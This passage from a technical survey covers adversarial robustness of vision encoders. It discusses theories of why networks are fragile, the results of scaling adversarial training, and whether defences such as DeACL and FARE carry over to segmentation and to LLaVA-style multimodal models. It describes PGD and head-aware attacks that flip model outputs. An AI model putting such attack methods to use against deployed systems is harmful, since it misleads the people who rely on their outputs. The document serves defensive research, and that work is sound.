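It is uncertain how far this applies to photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that training against an arbitrarily strong attacker can still give perfect clean accuracy on Gaussian data, which doesn't happen with CIFAR-10. The extra examples may also be easy to get, since encoder developers have billions of unlabelled images and, according to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), such images can supply almost all of what is missing.

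The second shortage concerns parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. Suppose that a model with *p* parameters fits *n* training examples of dimension *d*, and that its squared error is lower than the noise in the labels by a margin τ. If σ² is the noise level, then with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

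$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}}$$

A model with about *n* parameters can fit *n* training examples of dimension *d*, but its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of √*d*. A smooth fit needs about *n* × *d* parameters.

The theorem has three assumptions.

- The model's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and none of the parameters is enormous.
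- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. A mixture of such distributions, for example one per class, is also allowed.
- The labels contain some noise that the inputs can't predict.

The proof is a counting argument that starts with one smooth function, with Lipschitz constant *L*, fixed before seeing any data. By isoperimetry, this function is almost constant, so it outputs at least one of the two labels with probability at most about exp(−*d*/*L*²). If both labels are common, the chance that it fits all *n* examples is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) distinct functions. One of them is likely to fit only if *p* is at least about *nd*/*L*², and rearranging this gives the law.

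#### What the law implies for large models

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust ImageNet model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call the estimate "highly speculative", and it depends almost entirely on *d*, the assumed dimension of the data. They reduced *d* from about 200,000 to a few thousand because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. They also cite an estimate that *d* is about 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, which networks had already reached.

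The law is also less demanding with its constants included. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates it with a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. Even if we count every pixel value as a dimension and set the distribution's constant to 1, the guaranteed Lipschitz constant exceeds 1 only for ImageNet models with fewer than about 10 million parameters. The true requirement could be much higher than the proof guarantees, but the theorem alone doesn't show that today's encoders are too small.

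Both results set minimum requirements for robustness but don't imply that a model meeting them will be robust, so they are consistent with the failure of larger encoders under ordinary training. They do suggest that size and data matter once a developer trains for robustness, which the next section examines.

The law also suggests why scaling up both model and dataset might not help even then. Adding parameters lowers the bound, but adding images raises it. From the largest DINOv2 to the largest DINOv3, the number of parameters rose about sixfold and the number of curated images about twelvefold, so the ratio of images to parameters, *n*/*p*, roughly doubled. This is only an analogy, because the law concerns models that fit noisy labels and DINO encoders learn without labels.

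### Does accuracy conflict with robustness?

In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust to adversarial attack. The label is +1 or −1. One strong input equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other *d* inputs are weak, and each is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by a tiny amount η towards the label.

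With 150,528 weak inputs and η = 3/√*d*, each weak input is shifted by only 0.0077, which is useless alone, but the average of them all gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by 2η, or about 0.015, can turn each shift of +η into −η. The weak inputs then look exactly like those of the other class, so their average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot reverse the strong input, because that would take a change of 2.

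A classifier can therefore use the strong input and be right 95% of the time with or without an attack, or use the weak ones and be more accurate on clean inputs but vulnerable to attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no combination of the inputs avoids this trade-off. On this task, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The obvious objection is that people recognise photographs very well and aren't fooled by the changes that fool networks. If a person can label both the clean and the altered image correctly, both images contain the information needed to do so, which the artificial task leaves out. The comparison is limited because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain and run a white-box attack on it. But a defence only has to handle images whose content people can still recognise, and those images have a right answer by definition.

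Ilyas and colleagues give a mathematical version of this objection. They describe two classes that a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust boundary can separate. Many other boundaries are just as accurate, and standard training produces a fragile one. A network can therefore lack robustness even when it could be robust without losing accuracy.

If accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflicted, more accurate encoders should be less robust. The measurements are inconclusive because undefended encoders already score close to zero under strong attacks and can't fall much further. DINOv2-G shows no such decline, since it kept slightly more of its retrieval score than the smaller versions did. A trade-off could still appear among models trained for robustness.

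### Features that share directions

A newer explanation starts inside the network. An encoder with a few hundred or thousand numbers per embedding may need to represent many more concepts than that. It can do so by giving each concept a direction in the embedding space and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If concept *i* has direction *v*ᵢ and strength *a*ᵢ, the network's reading of concept *j* is

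$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It is usually small because few concepts are present in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 concepts each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each one's activation by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "cat". Small changes add up across concepts here, as they did across pixels in the linear example.

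*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that very small networks became more than three times as vulnerable as superposition formed, but left open how much this matters in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether changing either superposition or vulnerability would change the other. They trained small networks to represent 100 features with 20 numbers. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, except for a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Training the networks on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

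They could test only the second direction in ResNet-18, a real image classifier, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition there. They estimated superposition indirectly, from how well a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, could reconstruct the network's activations. The autoencoder reconstructed activations more accurately in robust versions of the network, and PGD training raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the theory, but robust training could make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

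*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides the most precise tests. Its artificial task has a known right answer for every input, so the researchers can tell whether a change has altered the true class. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When it had fewer, attacks succeeded, and the changes found by PGD nearly matched those calculated from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

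In the same experiments, separately trained networks arranged features differently when those features occurred independently in the data, and only 5% of attacks transferred between the networks. When correlations in the data forced the networks into the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded at ten dimensions, where the classes no longer had to overlap, so a shortage of dimensions in that layer can't be the only cause of vulnerability. Superposition in earlier layers could still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues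 claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Under this account, the effect of scale depends on how many concepts an encoder represents per embedding dimension. A wider embedding has more room, which should reduce interference, but a better encoder may also learn more concepts. If the ratio stays the same, the weakness should too. None of these studies measures that ratio in DINOv2, CLIP or their successors, so the lack of change with scale neither supports nor contradicts the theory.

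### What ordinary training leaves out

All of these explanations are compatible with one fact about how developers train models. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss on the left, while resistance to attack requires a low value on the right:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[L_\theta(x)\big] \qquad\text{versus}\qquad \min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta)\big]$$

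DINO compares crops of the same image, and CLIP compares images with captions. Neither searches for the small image change that would do the most harm. Better data, longer training and more parameters lower the average loss, but the loss under the most harmful change can stay high. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a large enough network can represent a robust function, but standard training does not require the network to learn one.

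Adding random noise to the training images does little to protect against attacks. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, training with random changes of the same size as the attack lowered the error rate under attack only from 89.4% to 86.2%, while training on attacked images cut it to 17.9%. As the linear example shows, random changes almost never line up with the weights, so the network is hardly ever trained on the kind of change an attack uses.

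The lack of a penalty in ordinary training explains why the weakness can arise, but not why networks develop it so reliably or how hard it is to remove. The experiments below could distinguish between the candidate explanations.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes add up | Train one encoder design on the same scenes at several resolutions | Vulnerability stays the same as the pixel count grows |
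| Fragile but predictive patterns | Alter each image until DINOv2 embeds it like a second image, then train a new encoder to treat the two as a match | The new encoder learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs |
| Too few parameters or images | Train against attacks while varying model size and data separately | Robustness depends on neither |
| Accuracy conflicts with robustness | Compare the most accurate models with the most robust ones on the same images | One model leads on both measures |
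| Superposition | Reduce the overlap between features in a real encoder without training on attacks | Attacks succeed as easily as before |

The second experiment would extend the relabelling test to encoders that learn without labels, using only existing tools. The last experiment is the hardest because it requires the control over superposition that Gorton and Lewis lacked. A single negative result might also be misleading. Stevinson and colleagues note that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so removing one cause may expose the next.

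## How much does adversarial training achieve, and does scaling it up help?

In adversarial training, the most widely used defence against small pixel changes, developers attack a network while it is learning and train it on the altered images. The best ImageNet classifier trained this way labels 71% of images correctly under strong attack. That result used about a billion training images and covers only one task, with pixel changes limited to 4/255, half the 8/255 limit of many attacks described above.

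### Training against an attacker

Mądry and colleagues train the network directly on the worst-case loss, which ordinary training ignores:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the most harmful change δ to each image. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights θ so that even this change does little harm. In practice, one training step goes as follows.

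1. Take a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within the budget.
2. Run a few steps of PGD against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, then discard the attacked images.

The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed.

Step 4 might not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, implies that it does if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds, because the loss has kinks in many networks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

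In a linear model, adversarial training changes which inputs are worth using. The model's score for the right class is *y*(*w*·*x*), and the worst permitted change lowers that score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose one input has an average value of η*y*. Giving it a weight of size |*w*| adds up to η|*w*| to the average score but lets the attacker subtract ε|*w*|, so the input is worth using only if η is larger than ε. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker can change each weak input by 2η, so adversarial training would set those weights to zero and keep only the strong input. The model loses the last few points of clean accuracy because they came from inputs that an attacker can reverse.

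### What it costs

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, in addition to the passes for the weight update. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute. The factor is below eleven (ten attack steps plus the weight update) partly because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights.

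Training against attacks that take less computation can fail. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with a one-step attack and a large perturbation budget, it learned to handle that attack's narrow range of changes but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training would have made them accurate.

A larger network did better. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training, the same network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly.

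### Scaling on small images

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended classifiers with the AutoAttack set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, it lists the model by Mądry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy and an ordinary network at 0.0%. As of April 2026, the top entry was a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

Most of that improvement came from more data and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use generative models to make more. Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss on a mixture of clean and attacked test images:

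$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and *E* is the loss that would remain however large both became. *B* and *E* also depend on the quality of the generated images. With good images, the best use of 100 times more computation is about 9 times more parameters and 11 times more images.

According to the formula, the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about a point. The results support the view that robust learning needs more data and parameters than ordinary learning, because the loss falls as either grows.

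But the fitted value of *E* isn't zero, so the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times more than their best model used. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data and applies only to current methods, because a better training algorithm would change the curve.

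#### Some attacked images fool people too

To find out where the plateau comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their best model got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified these images. The three people were right about 64% of the time. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

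Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images "invalid" because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, since the attack had in effect turned the object into a different animal or vehicle. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the people's average accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%.

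So a benchmark with a fixed perturbation budget can include images that no longer support their labels, which makes 100% accuracy the wrong target for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 90% figure is rough, because it comes from three people looking at 32 × 32 pixel images that were altered to fool the network rather than people. Most of the network's remaining errors are still real failures, since invalid images account for well under half of them.

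#### Changing the design instead of the scale

Other researchers modify the network and keep the scale fixed. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module that rescales activations inside an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD. Under AutoAttack, a stronger test, it rose from 44.28% to 47.28%, a gain about a third as large.

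MeanSparse, which filters the activations of a network that is already robust, had a similar setback. Adding it to Bartoldson and colleagues' model seemed to raise robust accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the original model's score.

### Scaling to a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) scaled adversarial training up to the size of modern encoders with a two-stage method called AdvXL.

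In the first stage, an image encoder learns from web images and their captions, as CLIP does. The attacker changes each image so that its embedding matches its own caption less well than the other captions in the batch, and the encoder learns to restore the match. The text encoder comes from an existing CLIP-style model and stays frozen. This stage is long but uses little compute per image. Shrinking images from 224 to 112 pixels a side cuts the number of patches to a quarter, and using one attack step instead of three halves the remaining compute.

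The second stage is a short run on labelled ImageNet images at full size, with three attack steps. Adding this stage raised the robust accuracy of a ViT-B model trained only on ImageNet from 39.3% to 52.5%. Using three attack steps instead of one in the first stage made no difference to the final robust accuracy. One-step training probably worked here because the budget was small and a stronger attack followed.

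The table shows the results of scaling up adversarial training. "Under attack" means under 20-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, and computation is relative to the first row.

| Model | Images used besides ImageNet | Computation | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | None | 3 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | None | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 3 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
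| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 7 | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 18 | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

On ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H more than tripled the computation but raised accuracy under attack by only 0.2 points. With ImageNet-21K, the same move added 2.2 points. A larger model helps little when data is the limiting factor, as the CIFAR-10 formula also implies. In the last two rows, the dataset and the length of training change together, so their effects can't be separated.

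Clean and robust accuracy mostly rise together in the table. The most robust model is also the most accurate on clean images, which is evidence against a direct conflict between the two. They may still conflict at any fixed scale. In the ViT-B tests, for example, using one attack step instead of three in the second stage raised clean accuracy by two points and lowered robust accuracy by about the same amount.

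The largest model, ViT-g, has a billion parameters and used about 12 times the computation of the previous record holder. Wang, Li and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack under three limits on the attacker. The ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel value, the ℓ1 limit caps the total size of all the changes, and the ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the sum of their squares. They had trained the model using only the ℓ∞ limit.

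| Limit on the attacker (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Best earlier model (%) | AdvXL ViT-g (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: 4/255 | 59.6 | 71.0 |
| ℓ2: 2 | 56.2 | 70.4 |
| ℓ1: 75 | 33.8 | 46.7 |

All three scores rose by 11 to 14 points, so scale also improved resistance to kinds of change absent from training. But further gains may require much more computation. ViT-g used 60% more than a ViT-H trained the same way, and gained 1.2 points under the ℓ∞ limit and nothing on clean images.

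### The current ImageNet record and its price

Progress on the ImageNet leaderboard has slowed since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 186 models on RobustBench and found none newer than 2024. The top ImageNet entry, a Swin-L network with MeanSparse added, has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. AdvXL has almost nine points more robust accuracy, at 71.0%, but isn't among the leaderboard's 30 ImageNet models. Only one of those 30 used extra training data, which helps explain the gap.

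Even the top entry's lead over plain Swin-L, which scores 59.6%, is uncertain. Adapted attacks lowered the scores of MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10 by two to three points, and a similar drop here would erase the lead. The choice of test images matters about as much. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for a plain Swin-L on a sample of 1,000 images.

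How much clean accuracy a robust model loses depends on what we compare it with. The top entry is 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier, which reached 91.0% with far more training data. Robust ImageNet models score an average of 8.5 points lower than ordinary models of the same architecture. Bunzel took many of the ordinary models' scores from older training recipes, so a comparison with current recipes would probably show a larger loss.

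AdvXL narrows the gap in clean accuracy but does not close it. It classifies 83.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 88.4% for a linear head on a frozen DINOv3, which was never trained on attacked images.

### What the training doesn't cover

Developers have to choose the budget before training starts, and the objective covers only perturbations within it. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 and found that its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that value. A larger budget would cover stronger attacks, but in the linear example, raising ε makes more inputs too fragile to use, which lowers clean accuracy. With a large enough budget, the attacker can also change what the picture shows.

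Protection is weaker against changes of another shape. An ℓ1 limit of 75 lets an attacker turn 75 pixel values from black to white and leave the rest alone, which the ℓ∞ limit used in training forbids. AdvXL's accuracy is 46.7% under that limit, compared with 71.0% under the one it trained for. A smaller robust model in the same comparison, ConvNeXt-B, fell from 55.8% to 21.2%, so scale reduced this weakness considerably. (The limits aren't equally severe, so part of each drop may reflect a harder test.)

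A network can also be robust to attacks within its budget and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to search for pictures that one robust classifier confidently put in one class and another put in a different class. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 such pictures. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time.

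That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree. Exactly one of them matches any given person, so the average has to be 50%. A better test used 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robustness to small changes therefore doesn't guarantee that a network categorises images as people do.

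### Why the leading encoders don't use it

The published training recipes for CLIP, SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3 don't include attacked images, and their developers don't appear to have explained why. The extra compute is an obvious possible reason. Even AdvXL's compute-saving method at least doubles the passes through the network for each image, and Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that strong attacks at full resolution would have needed about 20 times more compute. Encoder developers also compete mainly on clean benchmarks, where adversarial training has so far lowered scores.

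AdvXL and *Double Visual Defense* (2025) show that adversarial pre-training is possible. *Double Visual Defense* adds adversarial attacks to CLIP's pre-training and then to the training of a LLaVA model built on that CLIP. Other groups have made robust versions of existing CLIP and DINO encoders. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL encoders inside multimodal models.

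Engineers who build on an encoder that wasn't adversarially trained have fewer options. *Dithering Defense* argues that adversarially training PaliGemma's SigLIP encoder would require retraining the whole multimodal model. The language model was trained to use the original encoder's embeddings, and adversarial training changes them.

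## Does robustness gained on one task carry over to others?

The robust classifiers in the previous section resist attacks on the task they were trained for. An encoder that feeds many heads needs protection that works for every head, including those not yet built. In published tests, robustness carries over partly to captioning and question answering. Fewer tests cover segmentation and depth estimation, and the broadest of these found almost no protection against an attacker who uses the head to craft the attack.

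### Fine-tuning DINO to hold its embedding steady

In 2024, Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether a defence developed for classification also protects segmentation and depth estimation. The defence, DeACL (decoupled adversarial contrastive learning), needs no labels. It makes a copy *f*_R of a trained encoder *f* and fine-tunes the copy to minimise

$$d\big(f_R(x),\,f(x)\big) \;+\; 2\,d\big(f_R(x_{\text{adv}}),\,f_R(x)\big)$$

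Here *d* grows as the cosine similarity between two embeddings falls, and *x*_adv is an attacked version of the image *x*. The first term keeps the copy's clean embeddings close to the original's, so they stay useful. The second term pulls the attacked image's embedding towards the clean one.

Kowalczuk and colleagues applied DeACL to a DINO ViT-B/16 from 2021, using ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. They then froze the encoder, trained linear heads on it and attacked it with a budget of 8/255.

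| Dataset and measure | Encoder | Clean | Encoder-level attack | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | Original | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | DeACL | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| STL10, accuracy | Original | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | DeACL | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| ADE20k, mIoU | Original | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | DeACL | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Cityscapes, mIoU | Original | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
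| | DeACL | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| NYU Depth, RMSE (lower is better) | Original | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| | DeACL | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

DeACL protects all three tasks against encoder-level attacks, but hardly at all against attacks that use the task head. On CIFAR-10, the encoder-level attack did 99% as much damage as the task-specific one before fine-tuning, but only 20% as much afterwards. A developer who ran only the encoder-level attack would have thought the problem mostly solved. The defence also lowers clean performance, most on the Cityscapes street scenes, where the score falls by a fifth.

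STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, is a partial exception. Accuracy under the task-specific attack reached 0.23, compared with 0.10 for guessing among its ten classes. The DeACL paper had reported good resistance to such attacks, but all its training, fine-tuning and testing used CIFAR-10. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that DeACL helps only when the fine-tuning and test images come from the same source.

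Two details of the set-up may also have contributed to the failure. The test attacks had twice the budget of the fine-tuning attacks. Kowalczuk and colleagues also describe DeACL's training attacks as targeting the original encoder, so the copy would never learn from attacks aimed at its own weights. Longer training added little, since nearly all the gains came in the first 10 of 100 passes through the data.

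They suggest fine-tuning against a task-specific attack for each intended task. That might work for a company with five known task heads, but it can't protect a public encoder whose later uses are unknown.

### How little movement a head can tolerate

An embedding can change little under attack and still be misclassified. Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and an attack lowers the cosine similarity to the clean embedding only to 0.95. The distance between the two embeddings is then √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. The head computes the right class's lead over a rival as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. If those weights have a norm of 10, moving the embedding by 0.32 in the worst direction reduces the lead by 3.2, which turns a lead of 2 into a deficit of 1.2.

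An attacker without access to the head doesn't know which direction is worst. In an embedding of 768 numbers, a random movement of the same length typically changes the lead by 3.2/√768, or about 0.11, and the answer stays the same. The example shows how one encoder can score 0.73 under one attack and 0.02 under the other, although encoder-level attacks don't move embeddings at random.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, prove the general rule for linear heads. An attack can't change the answer *y* if, for every other class *j*,

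$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \;\le\; \frac{s_y-s_j}{\|w_y-w_j\|}$$

where *s* is a class's score on the clean image and *w* is its weight vector. In the example, the right-hand side is 2/10 = 0.2, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.98. A head with larger weights or narrower leads needs an even steadier embedding, and the encoder's developer doesn't control either. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some images that fail it are still safe.

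They prove a similar bound for heads that output a number, such as a distance. Robustness therefore carries over to any linear head if the largest shift an attack can cause in the embedding is small enough for that head's weights.

In practice, how far an attack can move an embedding depends heavily on the images. Nern and colleagues took an encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet and measured this movement on other datasets. The average was 2.75 for Intel Image (scene photographs), 15.7 for CIFAR-10 and 53.2 for Fashion-MNIST (tiny grey pictures of clothing). Almost no test images from CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST met the condition above, and accuracy dropped steeply under attack. All three tasks are classification, so protection can fail on unfamiliar images even when the type of task stays the same. This supports Kowalczuk and colleagues' explanation of the STL10 result.

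*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to make the encoder robust before training a head on it. In a simplified model where each input mixes a few hidden features, ordinary pre-training can produce an encoder that leaves even the best head vulnerable to adversarial attack. If adversarial pre-training makes each neuron respond to a single feature, the robustness carries over to later tasks.

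### Making CLIP robust without breaking the systems that use it

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that a language model trained on one encoder's embeddings can't use another's. The paper compares two ways of fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder to resist attacks.

The older method, TeCoA, uses class labels. It embeds the text "a photo of a dog", and likewise for every other ImageNet class, and trains the encoder to match each attacked image *z* to the text *t*_y of its own class:

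$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(z),\,t_y)}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(z),\,t_k)}}$$

This loss doesn't penalize the encoder for losing distinctions that aren't needed to separate ImageNet's classes. It also ignores the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Fine-tuning can therefore change the length arbitrarily, which may degrade the output of a language model that uses the embedding without normalizing it.

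Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It trains the encoder to give every attacked image the embedding that the original CLIP gave the clean one:

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \big\|f(z)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|^2$$

The unaltered image is one of the permitted values of *z*, so a low loss also means that fine-tuning has barely moved the embeddings of clean images. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between image and text then barely changes. If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1.

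The fine-tuned encoder can thus replace the original in a trained multimodal model that uses CLIP, without the retraining that *Dithering Defense* describes for PaliGemma. Fine-tuning takes two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues swapped each encoder into LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used a budget of 4/255 for both fine-tuning and the attack, and computed the attack using the whole model. Each cell in the table gives the clean score and the score under attack.

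| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO captions (CIDEr) | Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 questions (%) | TextVQA questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 → 3.1 | 77.5 → 1.0 | 74.5 → 0.0 | 37.1 → 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 → 35.3 | 48.6 → 19.5 | 63.2 → 31.7 | 20.7 → 9.3 |
| FARE | 102.4 → 40.9 | 61.6 → 22.8 | 68.3 → 30.5 | 27.6 → 10.9 |

Neither encoder was fine-tuned on captions or questions, yet both substantially protect LLaVA against attacks designed for captioning and question answering. The DeACL result therefore does not hold in general. The matching budgets probably help, and FARE may also benefit from recomputing its training attacks on the current weights. The attacks may also be further from the true worst case here, because an attacker has to optimise a whole sentence through a large language model instead of one linear layer.

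FARE's loss covers the single embedding that CLIP compares with text, whereas LLaVA uses patch tokens. Some protection must therefore have spread to tokens outside the loss. That is encouraging for segmentation and depth estimation, whose heads also use patch tokens, but Schlarmann and colleagues tested neither task.

#### Adding captions to the training

In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a second term to FARE's loss. This term compares the attacked image with its own caption and with the most similar wrong caption in the batch, and penalises the encoder unless the image is closer to its own caption by at least 0.2 in cosine similarity. They trained every variant on COCO photographs. The table gives average scores under attack at 2/255.

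| Training loss | Zero-shot classification (%) | Captioning (CIDEr) | Question answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE's term | 37.7 | 39.2 | 29.0 |
| Caption term | 33.7 | 30.1 | 24.2 |
| FARE's term and caption term | 38.9 | 41.5 | 30.1 |
| FARE's term and class labels | 26.5 | 26.3 | 25.9 |

Adding captions to FARE's loss improves robustness by only one or two points and lowers clean performance by a similarly small amount. Adding class labels instead (last row) lowers robustness on all three tasks, even though classification is one of them. Training on labels from a limited set of categories seems to produce robustness that transfers poorly. COCO has only 80 categories, so labels from ImageNet's 1,000 might do less harm.

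All the fine-tuned encoders also lost clean accuracy, especially on images unlike COCO photographs. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes of satellite image, CLIP's accuracy fell from 63.1% to 10.1% after FARE, which is no better than guessing, and to 16.3% after dual fine-tuning. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Schlarmann and colleagues tested segmentation or depth estimation.

### Building the multimodal model around a robust encoder

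FARE has to stay close to CLIP's embeddings, which may limit how robust it can become. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) drops this constraint. It takes AdvXL encoders, already adversarially trained on web-scale data, and trains LLaVA's connector and language model to work with them. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, a June 2026 follow-up, extends this work and separates some of the causes.

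#### A cheap test before the expensive training

Training a multimodal model is costly, so both papers first check whether an encoder's features fit with language. In the 2026 version, the test has three steps.

1. Take a robust encoder *r* and the ordinary CLIP encoder *c*.
2. Train one linear layer *W* to translate the first encoder's features into CLIP's, by minimising 1 − cos(*c*(*x*), *W r*(*x*)).
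3. Classify images by comparing the translated features with CLIP's text embeddings, while attacking the images with ten steps of PGD at 1/255.

AdvXL encoders kept high accuracy in this test. Encoders adversarially trained on ImageNet alone did much worse, and in *Robust-LLaVA* the two smaller ones scored below 60% on every dataset. The test's ranking agreed with later results in LLaVA for the few encoders evaluated in both.

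#### What a robust encoder adds

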